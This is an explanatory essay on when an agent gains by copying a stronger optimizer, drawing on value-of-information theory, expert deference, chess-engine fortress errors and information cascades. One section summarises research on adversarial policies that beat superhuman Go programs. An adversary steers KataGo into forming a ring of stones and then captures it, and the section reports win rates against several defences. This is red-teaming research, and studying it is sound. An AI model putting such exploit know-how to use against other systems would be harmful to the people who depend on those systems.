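| What the agent learns | Bits | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the optimizer would play A | 0.99 | 0.036 |
| Whether it would play B | 0.88 | 0.120 |
| Whether it would play C | 0.58 | 0.056 |
| Which move it would play | 1.39 | 0.176 |
| The results of both B and C | 1.60 | 0.176 |

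Of the three yes-or-no questions, asking whether the answer is A yields the most bits but is worth the least. The order of the questions also matters. If the agent asks about A first, it gains 0.036 from 0.99 bits. Learning whether the answer is B or C, when it is not A, then adds 0.140 from only 0.40 bits.

The forum writer John Wentworth asked a related question about control: how many bits of optimization can one bit of observation unlock? In the simplest case, the answer is one. If a lamp's switch is equally likely to be wired either way round, someone who can't see the wiring has a 50% chance of turning the lamp on, whichever position they choose. Learning the wiring, which is one bit, gives them complete control over the lamp's two possible states. Wentworth conjectured that, in general, observing N more bits could never add more than N bits of optimization.

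The conjecture is false. One bit of observation can unlock arbitrarily many bits of optimization, as dr s (2023) reports in *One bit of observation can unlock many of optimization*. In the counterexample, a channel transmits a million-bit message only if the sender also supplies the right 50-bit password. A sender who has to guess the password gets about a billionth of a bit through on average, while one who knows it gets a million bits through.

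Some readers thought this was cheating. Someone who steals the password to a rich player's account in an online game can do a lot, but only because the account already exists and the thief knows how the game works. Others objected that most of the world isn't built like a lock. One reply was that naming the right catalyst for making ammonia takes very few bits, yet it allows fertilizer and explosives to be made on an industrial scale. The response was that people needed a great many observations to discover the chemistry.

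These objections matter if we want to account for everything the agent knows. They matter less for the value of one more piece of information, because the agent's existing knowledge is already part of both terms of the formula. The thief knows the game with or without the password, so the value of the password is how much better the thief does with it than without it.

The Touchette–Lloyd theorem, from control theory, does relate bits one for one. Compared with the best possible without looking at the system, a controller can reduce uncertainty about the system's final state by at most one extra bit for each bit of information that its action carries about the starting state. But this limit applies to uncertainty, which doesn't measure how good the outcome is, since a certain defeat has as little uncertainty as a certain win.

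Suppose an agent has one try at opening a safe with a ten-digit binary code, and the contents have a utility of 1. Without help, its chance of success is 1 in 1,024. Each digit that the optimizer reveals doubles that chance, so the first digit adds about 0.001 to the agent's expected utility and the tenth adds 0.5. If the agent could take 0.6 instead of trying the safe, nine digits would be worth nothing, because they give it only an even chance of opening the safe and it would still take the 0.6. All ten digits would be worth 0.4, the difference between 1 and 0.6.

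### Hints too weak to matter

A single unreliable hint can be worthless for the same reason that nine digits out of ten can, though it carries much less information. In a variant of the three-move example, the agent can't hear the optimizer's move and instead gets a report on whether B wins. The report is as likely to be right when B wins as when it doesn't.

| Reliability of the report | Bits | Chance that B wins after a favorable report | Value |
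|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 0.30 | 0 |
| 60% | 0.02 | 0.39 | 0 |
| 70% | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 80% | 0.24 | 0.63 | 0.012 |
| 90% | 0.46 | 0.79 | 0.066 |
| 100% | 0.88 | 1.00 | 0.120 |

If the reliability is seven ninths (about 78%) or less, even a favorable report leaves B's chance at or below 0.6. The agent then plays A whatever it hears, so the report is worth zero, even though the agent is right to revise its beliefs in response.

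De Lara and Gossner (2019), in *Payoffs-Beliefs Duality and the Value of Information*, prove that information has zero value exactly when some action that was best beforehand remains best after every message the agent might receive, as is the case here. Otherwise, its value is positive.

Roy Radner and Joseph Stiglitz proved a more general result about weak information in 1984. *Another Look at the Radner-Stiglitz Nonconcavity in the Value of Information* (Chade and Schlee, 2001) restates it and examines its assumptions. Suppose the amount of information increases gradually from zero, with the probabilities of the possible messages changing smoothly and the agent's best choice changing continuously. The first small amount then has a marginal value of zero. With very little information, the agent acts almost as it would with none, and if it acted exactly the same, the good and bad news would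 cancel out on average and it would gain nothing.

Since information never has negative value, any information of this kind that is eventually useful must have increasing returns somewhere. Chade and Schlee note that, among other consequences, people won't buy small amounts of information, and the amount they do buy can jump when the price changes. In the example, suppose each percentage point of reliability above 50% costs the same. The agent should buy a perfectly reliable report if the price is below 0.0024 a point and nothing if it is higher, so an 80% report is not the best purchase at any price.

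The result does not hold when two actions are tied. If A were worth 0.3 instead of 0.6, the agent would be indifferent between A and B, and any evidence would lead it to prefer one of them. A report with 60% reliability would then be worth 0.042. Choices on a continuous scale behave differently, as De Lara and Gossner show with a customer who decides whether to insure something valuable and for how much. A hint shifts the customer's estimate of the risk slightly up or down, with equal probability. Someone who thinks the risk too small to insure against gains nothing from a small enough hint. Someone exactly on the threshold of buying gains in proportion to the size of the shift. Someone who already has a policy can adjust the cover a little and gains in proportion to the square of the shift, so halving the shift quarters the gain.

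Choosing a chess move is like deciding whether to insure at all, because a player can't adjust a move slightly in response to slightly different evidence. A vague hint from a strong player should therefore be worthless in most positions, and useful mainly when the agent rates two moves about equally.

### Rare answers and unreliable ones

A hint can also be weak because it is rare. Suppose the optimizer reveals its move with probability 0.01 and otherwise stays silent. The agent copies the move when it hears it, so the arrangement is worth 0.01 × 0.176 = 0.00176. This is small, but a report on B that is right 51% of the time is worth nothing. Radner and Stiglitz's theorem doesn't cover rare hints, because the agent's choice after hearing one doesn't approach its original choice as the hints become rarer. Chade and Schlee give a similar example, in which a message becomes less and less likely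 but remains conclusive whenever it arrives.

So the value of a small amount of information depends on how the agent receives it. A report on B that is exactly seven-ninths reliable is worth nothing, while a completely reliable report on B that arrives 23% of the time is worth about 0.028, even though both carry 0.20 bits.

Whitmeyer (2024) generalizes this in *Call the Dentist! A (Con-)Cavity in the Value of Information*. He measures the amount of information by how far it moves the agent's beliefs on average, for example in bits. If the agent always gets the most useful information of a given amount, the first small amount has positive marginal value and returns never increase. If it gets the least useful information of that amount and has finitely many actions, the first small amount is worthless from almost any starting belief. Both results apply to the same decisions, so information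 need not have increasing returns.

De Lara and Gilotte (2007), in *A tight sufficient condition for Radner-Stiglitz nonconcavity in the value of information*, find that the marginal value of information is zero for every decision-maker, whatever it wants, if the average shift in belief shrinks faster than the quantity of information does. The rare answer doesn't meet this condition, because halving its probability only halves the average shift.

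### Which decisions make information more valuable

The same answer can be worth more in one decision than in another. In the three-move example, how much it is worth depends on the value of the safe move A.

| Value of A | Expected utility alone | Expected utility with the answer | Value of the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.3 | 0.440 | 0.140 |
| 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.608 | 0.308 |
| 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.776 | 0.176 |
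| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.944 | 0.044 |

The answer is worth most when A is exactly as good as B looks. If A is worse than that, improving it helps only the advised agent, which can fall back on A when B and C both lose. If A is better than that, improving it helps the unadvised agent more, because that agent always plays A.

Whitmeyer (2026), in *Making Information More Valuable*, asks which changes to a decision make information at least as valuable, whatever the agent initially believes and whatever it might learn. Adding an option does this only if the new option becomes the best choice solely at beliefs where one particular existing option used to be best. Whitmeyer's example is a doctor treating an injured hand, which may have a sprain, a simple fracture or a displaced fracture. At first the doctor can only apply a cast or do nothing. Surgery meets the condition because it is best only when the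 doctor is confident that the fracture is displaced. Rehabilitation exercises don't, because they are a reasonable compromise when the doctor is torn between a cast and no treatment, and so replace each of those options at some beliefs. A doctor who was exactly torn could previously use any evidence, however weak, to choose between the two, but once exercises are available, weak evidence no longer changes the treatment.

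Move A is a compromise of this kind. Without it, the agent would play B, and the full answer would be worth 0.140. Adding A at 0.6 raises the value of the full answer to 0.176, but lowers the value of a 70% reliable report on B from 0.026 to zero. Without A, an unfavorable report would make the agent switch from B to C, but with A available, the agent ignores the report.

Removing options doesn't reliably make information more valuable either. Whitmeyer shows that it can't make every kind of information at least as valuable from every starting belief, unless the removed options were never needed or were the only ones needed. It can still raise the value of an answer in particular cases. If A is worth 0.9, removing it raises the value of knowing the optimizer's move from 0.044 to 0.140, though the agent is worse off both with the answer and without it. The value of an answer is therefore a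 poor measure of how good the agent's position is.

Raising the stakes is a more reliable way to make information valuable than making the agent more averse to risk, which can raise or lower information's value. If every utility is ten times as large, knowing the optimizer's move is worth 1.76 instead of 0.176. Even when a change makes all information more valuable, the agent may not buy more of it. Whitmeyer proves that the agent will buy more if there are only two possible states. With three or more, it may instead buy different information that can't be ranked as more or less informative than what it bought before.

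*Adding Decision Problem Makes Information More Valuable* (De Lara, 2026) shows when one decision makes every kind of information at least as valuable as a second decision does. This happens if and only if the first is equivalent to facing the second plus a separate decision, made at the same time, with the two payoffs added. For example, the side bet on C doesn't limit the agent's choice of move, so it raises the value of the optimizer's answer from 0.176 to 0.190. If the agent is playing the same position on two boards, the answer is worth 0.352. A separate decision leaves the original choice unchanged, whereas a new option within the original decision competes with the existing ones and can make information less useful for choosing between them.

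## When the stronger optimizer should be copied

An optimizer that is stronger on average can still be wrong in the current state. The agent therefore needs to know how good a move is likely to be, given that the optimizer chose it there.

Suppose the agent has a safe move worth 0.6. The optimizer, which has the same goal, names a sacrifice worth 1 if it wins and 0 if it loses. The agent should copy the optimizer only if the chance that the sacrifice wins, given that the optimizer named it, is above 0.6.

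That chance depends on three numbers. Let *p* be the agent's probability that the sacrifice wins before it hears anything, *h* the probability that the optimizer names the sacrifice if it wins, and *f* the probability that the optimizer names it if it loses. Then

P(wins | named) = ph / (ph + (1 − p)f)

The table gives the result for an optimizer that names 90% of winning sacrifices.

| Agent's initial probability | Names 5% of losing sacrifices | Names 10% | Names 20% |
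|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0.89 | 0.79 | 0.66 |
| 0.10 | 0.67 | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| 0.02 | 0.27 | 0.16 | 0.08 |

The worse a move looks to the agent, the more reliable the optimizer has to be. An agent that initially gives a sacrifice a 0.30 probability of winning should copy an optimizer that names up to about 26% of losing sacrifices, but if the initial probability is 0.02, the agent should copy only an optimizer that names fewer than about 1.2% of them. The initial probability should reflect how often moves that look like this to the agent turn out to win. For a beginner that may be fairly often, so a weak player shouldn't dismiss a move just because it looks absurd.

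The agent can't learn *f* from a rating, because a rating averages over many kinds of position. Suppose 80% of the positions in which the optimizer names a sacrifice are open and 20% are closed, with pawns blocking the board. Its sacrifices win 90% of the time in open positions and 40% of the time in closed ones. An agent that always copies gets 0.80 on average, well above the 0.6 it would get by always playing safe. But in a closed position, copying gets it 0.2 less than playing safe would. An agent that can tell the two apart can get 0.84 by copying only in open positions.

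### Instrumental efficiency

The agent can skip these calculations if the optimizer is instrumentally efficient relative to it, meaning that the optimizer's choices always serve its own goals at least as well as the best plan the agent can think of. Arbital's *Epistemic and instrumental efficiency* explains that this relation is specific to an optimizer, an agent and a domain.

The agent in the example can think of the safe move. If the optimizer is efficient relative to it and shares its goals, the optimizer will name the sacrifice only if the sacrifice is worth at least 0.6. So copying the optimizer can't lower the agent's expected utility, however bad the sacrifice looks.

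If we can think of an option Y that would serve an efficient optimizer's goals better than X, we should expect it not to do X. If it does X anyway, either Y has a flaw that we missed or X is better than we thought. A strange move from RandomBlue is no evidence that the move is good, because RandomBlue picks its moves at random.

According to Arbital, ordinary players should treat a modern chess program as efficient relative to them, since they will never find a better move by studying the board. This advice doesn't extend to the strongest humans with hours to think, because some of the program's apparent mistakes may be real ones. Perfect players exist for tic-tac-toe, but Arbital says no known agent is efficient relative to all of humanity outside very limited domains. Corporations aren't, since share prices often rise when a company fires its chief executive, which suggests that many outsiders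 had already seen that keeping the executive was a mistake.

In the comments, the AI researcher Paul Christiano objected that efficiency amounts to being "smarter in every way", whereas arguments about powerful AI usually concern systems that are smarter in some ways. He thought that when a system becomes smarter in every way, there is a qualitative change in how hard it is for humans to do anything useful, but not in the safety problem or economic value. He concluded that efficiency is sufficient for many interesting phenomena but necessary for almost none.

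Yudkowsky replied that efficiency is a very plausible result of enough cognitive power and has precedents in market prices and game-playing programs. Assuming efficiency is also a quick way to rebut predictions that a very capable AI will pursue a goal in a way that a human could easily improve on. He conceded that the assumption is often stronger than the conclusion requires.

Christiano's point also applies to copying. In the open positions above, the optimizer's sacrifices lose one time in ten. If the agent can foresee a few of those losses, the optimizer is not efficient relative to the agent, but the agent should still copy the optimizer whenever the agent has no specific reason to expect a loss.

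### Free to ignore the answer, or bound to follow it

An agent can usually ignore a bad recommendation, but sometimes it has to follow one. For example, a patient may have given someone else the power to decide on treatment, and a junior partner in a team game may have to play the captain's move.

Suppose the optimizer names the sacrifice half the time and the safe move otherwise, and the agent would never sacrifice unless told to. The table shows how much copying the optimizer changes the agent's expected utility, compared with always playing safe.

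| Chance that a named sacrifice wins | Agent free to ignore it | Agent bound to follow it |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | +0.15 | +0.15 |
| 0.7 | +0.05 | +0.05 |
| 0.6 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.4 | 0 | −0.10 |
| 0.1 | 0 | −0.25 |

The zeros in the middle column illustrate the rule that the value of information is never negative. I. J. Good proved this in 1967 for a rational agent that can look at free evidence before choosing, and showed that the value is positive if the evidence has any chance of improving the choice. *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (Torsell, 2024) finds an early version of the argument in a 1931 paper by Hosiasson, and Frank Ramsey had anticipated the result in an unpublished note.

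Good's theorem assumes that learning the evidence doesn't change what the actions are worth. *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem* describes a reader choosing between a crime novel and a biography. The reader prefers the crime novel, but a plot summary that names the villain would spoil it. Someone who solves chess puzzles for pleasure has the same reason not to ask an engine for the answer.

The same post gives a case in which advice that is 90% reliable does harm. A psychologist predicts which of two boxes a person will take when nothing favours either, and puts a dollar in that box. Someone who saw where the dollar went offers the person a note naming the box, and the person is 90% confident that the note is right. Without the note, the person can expect to find the dollar. After reading it, they will take the box it names, which is worth only 90 cents on average. They can't simply ignore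 the note, because reading it disturbs the choice that the psychologist had predicted. (The example assumes causal decision theory, which judges an action by what it would bring about.)

### Misreading the evidence

Good's theorem also assumes that the agent draws the right conclusions from what it learns. *Game Theory Without Partitions, and Applications to Speculation and Consensus* (Geanakoplos 2021, first circulated in 1989) shows how an agent can lose by taking a message at face value.

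One of his examples can be restated in terms of chess. An attack faces a trap on the left with probability 2/7, a trap on the right with probability 2/7, and no trap with probability 3/7. Attacking gains 1 if there is no trap and loses 1 if there is one, while waiting is worth 0. A strong player checks both sides and reports each one that is safe.

If the agent hears only that the right side is safe, the trap must be on the left, since otherwise the strong player would have called the left side safe too. An agent that overlooks this rules out only a trap on the right. It then thinks there is a 3/5 chance of no trap and attacks. It makes the same mistake when it hears only that the left side is safe, and it rightly attacks when it hears that both sides are safe. So it always attacks and averages −1/7. Without any report it would have waited and got 0, and with careful reasoning it would have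 averaged 3/7.

In another of Geanakoplos's examples, states a, b and c are equally likely, and a bet pays −2, −2 and 3. In state b, the agent rules out a and considers b and c equally likely, so it bets and loses 2. In the other two states, it rules out nothing and declines. Its average payoff is −2/3, whereas an agent that knew nothing would always decline and get 0. The first agent would have avoided the loss if it had noticed that it rules out a only when the state is b.

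Not every such mistake does harm. Suppose an agent notices when its horse is winning, but learns nothing from the absence of good news when the horse is losing. A bet pays 1 if the horse wins and −2 if it loses, and the two are equally likely. The agent then bets only when it knows the horse is winning, and averages 1/2.

Geanakoplos proves that extra information can't lower the agent's expected utility in any decision if its reasoning meets three conditions:

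- It always considers the true state possible.
- If it knows something in one state, it also knows it in every state that it then considers possible.
- Any two sets of states that it might consider possible either have no state in common or lie one inside the other.

If any of these conditions fails, there is some decision where the agent would do better with less information. The third condition fails in the trap example because the agent thinks either "left trap or no trap" or "right trap or no trap", and these sets overlap without one containing the other.

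### Trusting someone with every decision

An agent that must follow advice needs stronger assurance than Good's theorem gives. In *Deference Done Better*, Dorst, Levinstein and colleagues (2021) ask when someone should be willing to let an expert decide for them.

In their model, a person faces a finite set of possible worlds and doesn't know exactly what probabilities the expert assigns to them. A decision problem is a finite set of options, each with a utility in every world. The expert recommends an option with the highest expected utility by the expert's own probabilities. The person *values* the expert if, in every possible decision problem, they expect to do at least as well by following the recommendation as by taking any single option.

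The person *totally trusts* the expert if, for every numerical quantity X and every threshold t,

E[ X | the expert's estimate of X is at least t ] ≥ t

The left side is the person's own estimate of X once they learn that the expert's estimate is at least t. Dorst and colleagues proved that a person totally trusts an expert if and only if they value the expert.

The copying threshold is a special case of total trust. If X is the sacrifice's utility and t is 0.6, total trust requires the agent to rate the sacrifice at 0.6 or more on learning that the optimizer does. Suppose instead that the agent would rate it at only 0.5, and that the safe move is worth very slightly less than 0.6. The optimizer takes the sacrifice whenever it rates it at 0.6 or more, but the agent expects only 0.5 in those cases, so the agent would rather play safe every time. Dorst and colleagues use this argument to show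 that without total trust, there is some decision the agent would not want to hand over.

Total trust has to cover every quantity, including the payoffs of bets. Dorst and colleagues found a case in which a person passes a similar test for every proposition but would still expect to lose by handing a decision to the expert. The person assigns probabilities of 0.17, 0.56 and 0.27 to three worlds, in which a bet pays 29, −3 and −13 respectively. The expert would take the bet whichever world is actual, but its expected value by the person's own probabilities is −0.26.

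Deferring to an expert can't always mean adopting the expert's exact probabilities, because experts can be *modest*, meaning unsure whether their own probabilities are the expert ones. Once we learn whose probabilities are the expert ones, we know something a modest expert didn't, so our probabilities shouldn't match theirs exactly.

A common repair is to adopt the probabilities that the expert would have after also learning which probabilities are the expert's. But that permits deference to an expert who is always wrong. Suppose there are two worlds, and the expert always gives 0.8 to the false one. The expert would correct the error after learning which probabilities are the expert's, so the repaired principle still permits deference. Yet if each bet pays 1 when right and −1 when wrong, a person who lets the expert choose the bet is certain to lose 1. Someone who considers the worlds equally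 likely and chooses without help has an expected payoff of 0. A person who knows how the expert errs and is free to do the opposite is certain to win 1.

An expert can also deserve total trust without being certain of the truth. Suppose the expert assigns the true world probability 0.9 when it is a and 0.8 when it is b. A person who considers the two equally likely would hand over any decision about them, but might do better with the expert's probabilities than with the expert's choice. For example, suppose a bet on a wins 1 or loses 10. The expert declines it in both worlds, since even a 0.9 chance of winning gives it an expected value of −0.1, so the person learns nothing about which world is true from hearing "decline". If they instead hear that the expert assigns a probability 0.9, they know that a is the true world and can take the bet and win.

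The theorem covers every decision, which is more than most agents need. Dorst and colleagues point out that we defer to a weather forecaster about tomorrow's weather but not about whether to throw out last weekend's bananas. An agent facing one chess position needs even less, because it only has to know whether the optimizer's move there is likely to be better than its own.

### Fortresses

A *fortress* in chess is a defensive arrangement that the stronger side can't break through, however many extra pieces it has. Humans can often see that nothing can get in, but an engine that relies on searching ahead detects only that it still has much more material.

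*Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (Monroe and Chalmers, 2024) describes a game in which Leela Chess Zero built a fortress against Stockfish from a lost position. After examining 11 billion positions, Stockfish rated its advantage at +7, and its rating stayed above +3 for more than 100 moves. A rating of +3 corresponds to a winning chance of over 99%, but the game was a draw. Given the same position, the largest network in the study assigned a 92.8% probability to the only move that draws and a 76% probability to a draw.

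*Man and machine* (McShane, 2025) reports a similar game from April 2025. Stockfish evaluated its position as practically won, but Leela gave up its queen to build a fortress and drew after 132 moves. Stockfish still won the match, so an agent choosing one engine to copy for the whole match would have had good reason to pick Stockfish, even though it misjudged this position.

Once a fortress is complete, misjudging it does little harm, because no move wins anyway. The error matters more before then, when a player can still choose another line. If the optimizer recommends a line that it rates as a certain win but that leads to a fortress, the line is worth only 0.5, the value of a draw. An agent with a safe move worth 0.6 would lose 0.1 by copying the optimizer.

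The agent can't assume that Stockfish is wrong about every fortress. *Diversifying AI* (2023) tested it on variations of the Penrose position, a fortress. Stockfish misjudged some and correctly called others draws, even where its earlier errors made this surprising. In one variation, a white knight prevents Black from holding a fortress, and Stockfish called that position a draw too. Leela isn't reliable either. According to *Stockfish is not a chess superintelligence (and it doesn't need to be)*, it does no better than Stockfish on the kind of constructed fortress that humans easily see is a draw.

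One commenter on that post explained why the weakness lasted. Stockfish's developers test each change by having the program play itself. Fortresses are rare, so detecting them improved average results too little to justify the extra complexity. The Stockfish team says that version 18, released in 2026, evaluates fortresses significantly better than earlier versions. Stockfish 19 is up to 44 rating points stronger than version 18, though its release notes don't mention fortresses.

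Simple endgames show how unevenly errors can fall, because tablebases (databases of exact solutions) reveal every mistake. In *Stockfish or Leela Chess Zero?*, Sadmine, Husna and Müller (2023) checked the moves that the two engines' neural networks chose without searching ahead. Overall, Stockfish's network spoiled about 1.5% of winning positions and 1.7% of drawn ones. It made no mistakes in almost 22,000 winning positions with a rook against a bare king, but it lost 9.6% of the drawn positions with a queen against a rook. In winning positions with a queen and rook against a pawn, 87% of its mistakes came when White was attacking the pawn, where human players usually capture it. Even a small amount of search removed many of the errors in the endgames where the researchers tried it, so these figures don't describe the engines at full strength.

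### Beating superhuman Go programs

Fortresses usually turn a win into a draw. In the board game Go, an opponent can make a superhuman program lose.

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained an adversary against KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program. The adversary played many games against a fixed copy of KataGo and learned only from its own moves. While searching ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. It won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings.

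Amateurs can beat the adversary. It gets KataGo to form a ring of stones around one of its groups, then surrounds and captures the ring, a danger KataGo doesn't detect in time. Human experts have learned to use this attack without a computer's help, and it also works on other superhuman Go programs.

*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested three defences. The first was one KataGo's developer had already adopted, adding positions from the attack to its training. The second was nine rounds of training in which an adversary looked for new attacks and KataGo learned to resist them. The third replaced the usual kind of neural network with a vision transformer, in case the network's design caused the weakness. Tseng and colleagues then trained new adversaries against each defended program. The table shows how often these adversaries won. More search makes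 a program stronger, and KataGo is already superhuman at 64 positions per move.

| Defended program | Positions searched per move | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo trained on attack positions, December 2023 | 512 | 91% |
| The same program, against a different adversary | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo trained on attack positions, May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds of attack and defence | 512 | 81% |
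| The same program, against the last adversary from those rounds | 65,536 | 42% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

The 91% comes from a new trick in which KataGo needlessly gives away two stones and the rules then forbid it from recapturing. The other attacks in the table are variants of the original ring. More search often helps KataGo. *Beyond the Board*, an account of the research by the organization FAR.AI, reports that the adversary with the 65% win rate won 27% of games when KataGo searched 65,536 positions. The adversary that won 81% of games when KataGo searched 512 positions won 4% when it searched 4,096.

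The defences did work against attacks that the programs had trained on. After KataGo trained on positions from the original attack, it never lost to the original adversary, and Tseng and colleagues found that defending against any fixed attack took little computing power. But what the programs learned did not carry over to slightly different rings, which humans find no harder to handle. New attacks also took relatively little computing power to find. The one that won 91% of its games took 6% as much to train as the program it beat.

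These results also undermine an Arbital commenter's argument that any superintelligence must be efficient at every task. The argument depends on such a system predicting its own errors better than humans can and correcting any it finds. KataGo is far stronger than any human in ordinary play, yet an amateur who knows about the rings can predict a mistake that KataGo doesn't. So a system can be stronger than humans overall without being better at predicting its own errors.

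An agent that copies KataGo also has to consider how the position arose. KataGo's record in ordinary games reflects only the positions that arise in those games, but an opponent who knows its weakness can aim for positions where it fails. In the earlier example, 20% of the positions were closed, and always copying was worth 0.80. If an opponent can raise that share to 60%, always copying is worth 0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.60, the same as the safe move. An agent that recognizes closed positions and plays safe in them still gets 0.72.

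## What the action reveals about the state

In most decisions, unlike in chess and Go, the agent can't see the whole state. The optimizer may then choose better because it has seen something the agent hasn't, and the agent can treat that choice as evidence of what the optimizer saw.

Bob's earlier inference, that there is probably cheese on the left because Alice is after it and turned that way, is an example. If he knows that the cheese is down one of two corridors, Bayes' rule gives the strength of the inference:

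odds afterwards = odds beforehand × P(Alice turns left if the cheese is on the left) / P(Alice turns left if the cheese is on the right)

Bob starts with a probability of 0.2 that the cheese is on the left, or odds of 1 to 4. If Alice picks the correct corridor 95% of the time, the fraction is 0.95/0.05 = 19. The odds become 19 to 4, and Bob's probability rises to 0.83. But if Alice turns left 60% of the time even when the cheese is on the right, the fraction is only about 1.6 and Bob's probability rises to 0.28.

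### What a choice of road reveals

Suppose an agent must choose between two roads. The left-hand road takes 10, 30 or 60 minutes, each equally likely, depending on the traffic. The right-hand road always takes 40. Without help, the agent takes the left-hand road, which averages 33.3 minutes. The optimizer has seen the traffic and always takes the faster road, so it goes right only when the left-hand road takes 60 minutes. An agent that copies it averages (10 + 30 + 40)/3 = 26.7 minutes, which saves 6.7 minutes. The agent would save no more by seeing the traffic itself, since it has the same goal as the optimizer.

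Now suppose the agent has to catch a train and wants to leave as late as possible. If the optimizer goes left, the journey could take 10 or 30 minutes, so the agent has to allow 30.

| What the agent learns | Average journey if it leaves at once (minutes) | Average time it must allow for the train (minutes) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 33.3 | 40 |
| The optimizer's road | 26.7 | 33.3 |
| The traffic on the left-hand road | 26.7 | 26.7 |

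With no information, the agent takes the right-hand road to the station, because the left-hand road might take an hour. Learning which road the optimizer would take saves the agent 6.7 minutes, while learning the traffic saves 13.3. If the optimizer were catching the same train, and the agent could learn its departure time as well as its road, the agent would save the full 13.3 minutes, because the optimizer would leave 10, 30 or 40 minutes before the train, exactly as long as the journey takes.

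The statistician David Blackwell found a way to compare sources of information without fixing a particular decision. As De Lara and Gossner explain, one source is more informative than another in Blackwell's sense if every agent, whatever its options and preferences, would do at least as well with it. Blackwell proved that this holds exactly when someone could produce the less informative source from the other by merging some of its messages or adding random errors, without looking at the state again.

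An optimizer's action reveals only part of what the optimizer knows. In the road example, the optimizer goes left whether the drive will take 10 minutes or 30, so its action doesn't reveal which. Knowing what the optimizer knows is therefore worth at least as much as knowing its action for every decision, and worth more for some, such as when to leave for the train.

The same turn is evidence of different things depending on the optimizer's options. Suppose the optimizer has a pass for a toll lane that cuts the right-hand road to 20 minutes. It goes left only when the left-hand road takes 10. If it goes right, an agent without a pass knows only that the left-hand road takes 30 or 60 minutes, so it also goes right. By copying the optimizer's turns, the agent averages 30 minutes and saves 3.3 minutes, compared with the 6.7 it would save by copying a driver without a pass.

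The ranking reverses for an agent with a pass. Seeing what another pass-holder does saves it 3.3 minutes, while seeing what a driver without a pass does saves nothing. Neither driver's choice is more informative than the other's in Blackwell's sense, because each is more useful to agents in that driver's own position.

A choice can also reveal how sure the optimizer is. De Lara and Gossner define the beliefs that an action reveals as all those under which it would be the best choice. Their example has two possible states and three actions. The first action yields 3 in state 1 and nothing in state 2, the second yields 2 in both, and the third yields nothing in state 1 and 2.5 in state 2. Someone who chooses the second action must give state 2 a probability between 1/3 and 4/5. Anyone who knew the state would have chosen one of the other actions, so an observer learns that this person is unsure,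 but learns little about which state is the true one.

### Copying people who may also be copying

So far, the optimizer has known everything that the agent knows. Often, though, each person knows something different and can see what others chose but not why. *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues, 2021) surveys research on such situations. Most of this research grew out of two 1992 papers, one by Abhijit Banerjee and the other by Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Ivo Welch.

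Here is the survey's simplest model, with roads added for illustration. One of two roads is clear and the other is jammed, and each is equally likely to be the clear one. Drivers set out one at a time. Each gets a private tip about which road is clear, and the tip is right with probability 0.7. Drivers can also see which roads earlier drivers took, but not their tips or travel times.

Ann goes first and follows her tip. Ben goes next. He follows his tip if it agrees with Ann's choice. If it disagrees, the evidence is evenly balanced, so he tosses a coin. Suppose both go left. Carla should now go left even if her own tip is to go right. Ann certainly had a tip for the left and Ben probably did, and together these slightly outweigh Carla's tip, so she is 57% confident that left is correct.

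Dan, who comes next, learns nothing from Carla's choice, because she would have gone left whatever her tip was. He is in the same position as she was, so he goes left too, and so does everyone after him. Bikhchandani and colleagues call this an *information cascade*. Everyone in it reasons correctly, yet the probability that the drivers settle on the clear road is only

p(p + 1) / (2(1 − p + p²))

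where *p* is the reliability of a tip. For tips that are 70% reliable, this is about 0.75, so about one time in four the drivers lock in on the jammed road. If they could see one another's tips instead of only their choices, later drivers would be almost certain to find the clear road. A thousand cars going left may reflect just two tips. The survey cites a 2010 study by Zhang as a real case with much higher stakes, in which patients turned down good donor kidneys because earlier patients in the queue had done so.

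A slightly stronger optimizer can make matters worse. Suppose Ann's tips are 71% reliable, everyone else's are 70% reliable, and everyone knows this. Ben and everyone else then always copy Ann, so they are right 71% of the time when they could eventually have been right 75% of the time. Later drivers gain from Ann's advantage in the long run only if she is more than about 75% reliable. According to the Talmud, judges in the Sanhedrin, the ancient Hebrew high court, voted in reverse order of seniority. Bikhchandani and colleagues point out that this order can reduce the undue influence of senior judges.

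Cascades are easy to break because they rest on little evidence. One public report about as reliable as a private tip can be enough to make the next driver's own tip matter again. In 2000, Lones Smith and Peter Sørensen showed that people eventually settle on the right choice if and only if private evidence can be arbitrarily strong in either direction. Someone with strong enough evidence can then choose differently from everyone else, and people who choose later can infer that they had a good reason, though learning can still be very slow.

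Giving people more options can help, because a finer choice can reveal more about the evidence behind it, but an added option can also hide that evidence. Suppose that, instead of choosing a road, people pick a number from 0 to 1, where the correct answer is either 0 or 1 and they lose the square of their error. If they can pick only 0 or 1, the first person's choice reveals their tip. If they can also pick 0.5, a person with a 70% reliable tip expects to lose 0.25 by picking it and 0.3 by following the tip. The first person therefore picks 0.5 whatever their tip was, which lowers their own expected loss but hides the tip from the others, who then also pick 0.5. With five evenly spaced options, the typical long-run error falls from 0.5 to less than 0.2.

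Even a continuous range of options doesn't always prevent a cascade. In Banerjee's model, people can choose any number from 0 to 1, but only the exact answer pays anything. A person who thinks an earlier choice might be exactly right has no reason to adjust it slightly, so later people can't infer that person's evidence from their choice.

### Separating goals from beliefs

Bob can infer where the cheese is only because he knows that Alice wants it. If she were trying to avoid it, the same left turn would be evidence that it was on the right. Suppose she always knows where the cheese is, and Bob initially considers the two corridors equally likely. If he is 90% sure that she wants the cheese and gives the remaining 10% to her avoiding it, her left turn raises his probability for the left corridor to 0.9. If he thinks she is equally likely to want it or avoid it, his probability stays at 0.5,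 even though she knows where the cheese is.

Similarly, a chess student who assumed that Leela was searching for the objectively best moves in its odds games would wrongly conclude that all its pawn sacrifices were sound.

An agent that knows the optimizer shares its goals and faces the same decision can copy the action without separating the optimizer's goals from its beliefs. Separating them becomes a problem when the agent is unsure of the optimizer's goals or wants to use the action to infer something about the state for another purpose.

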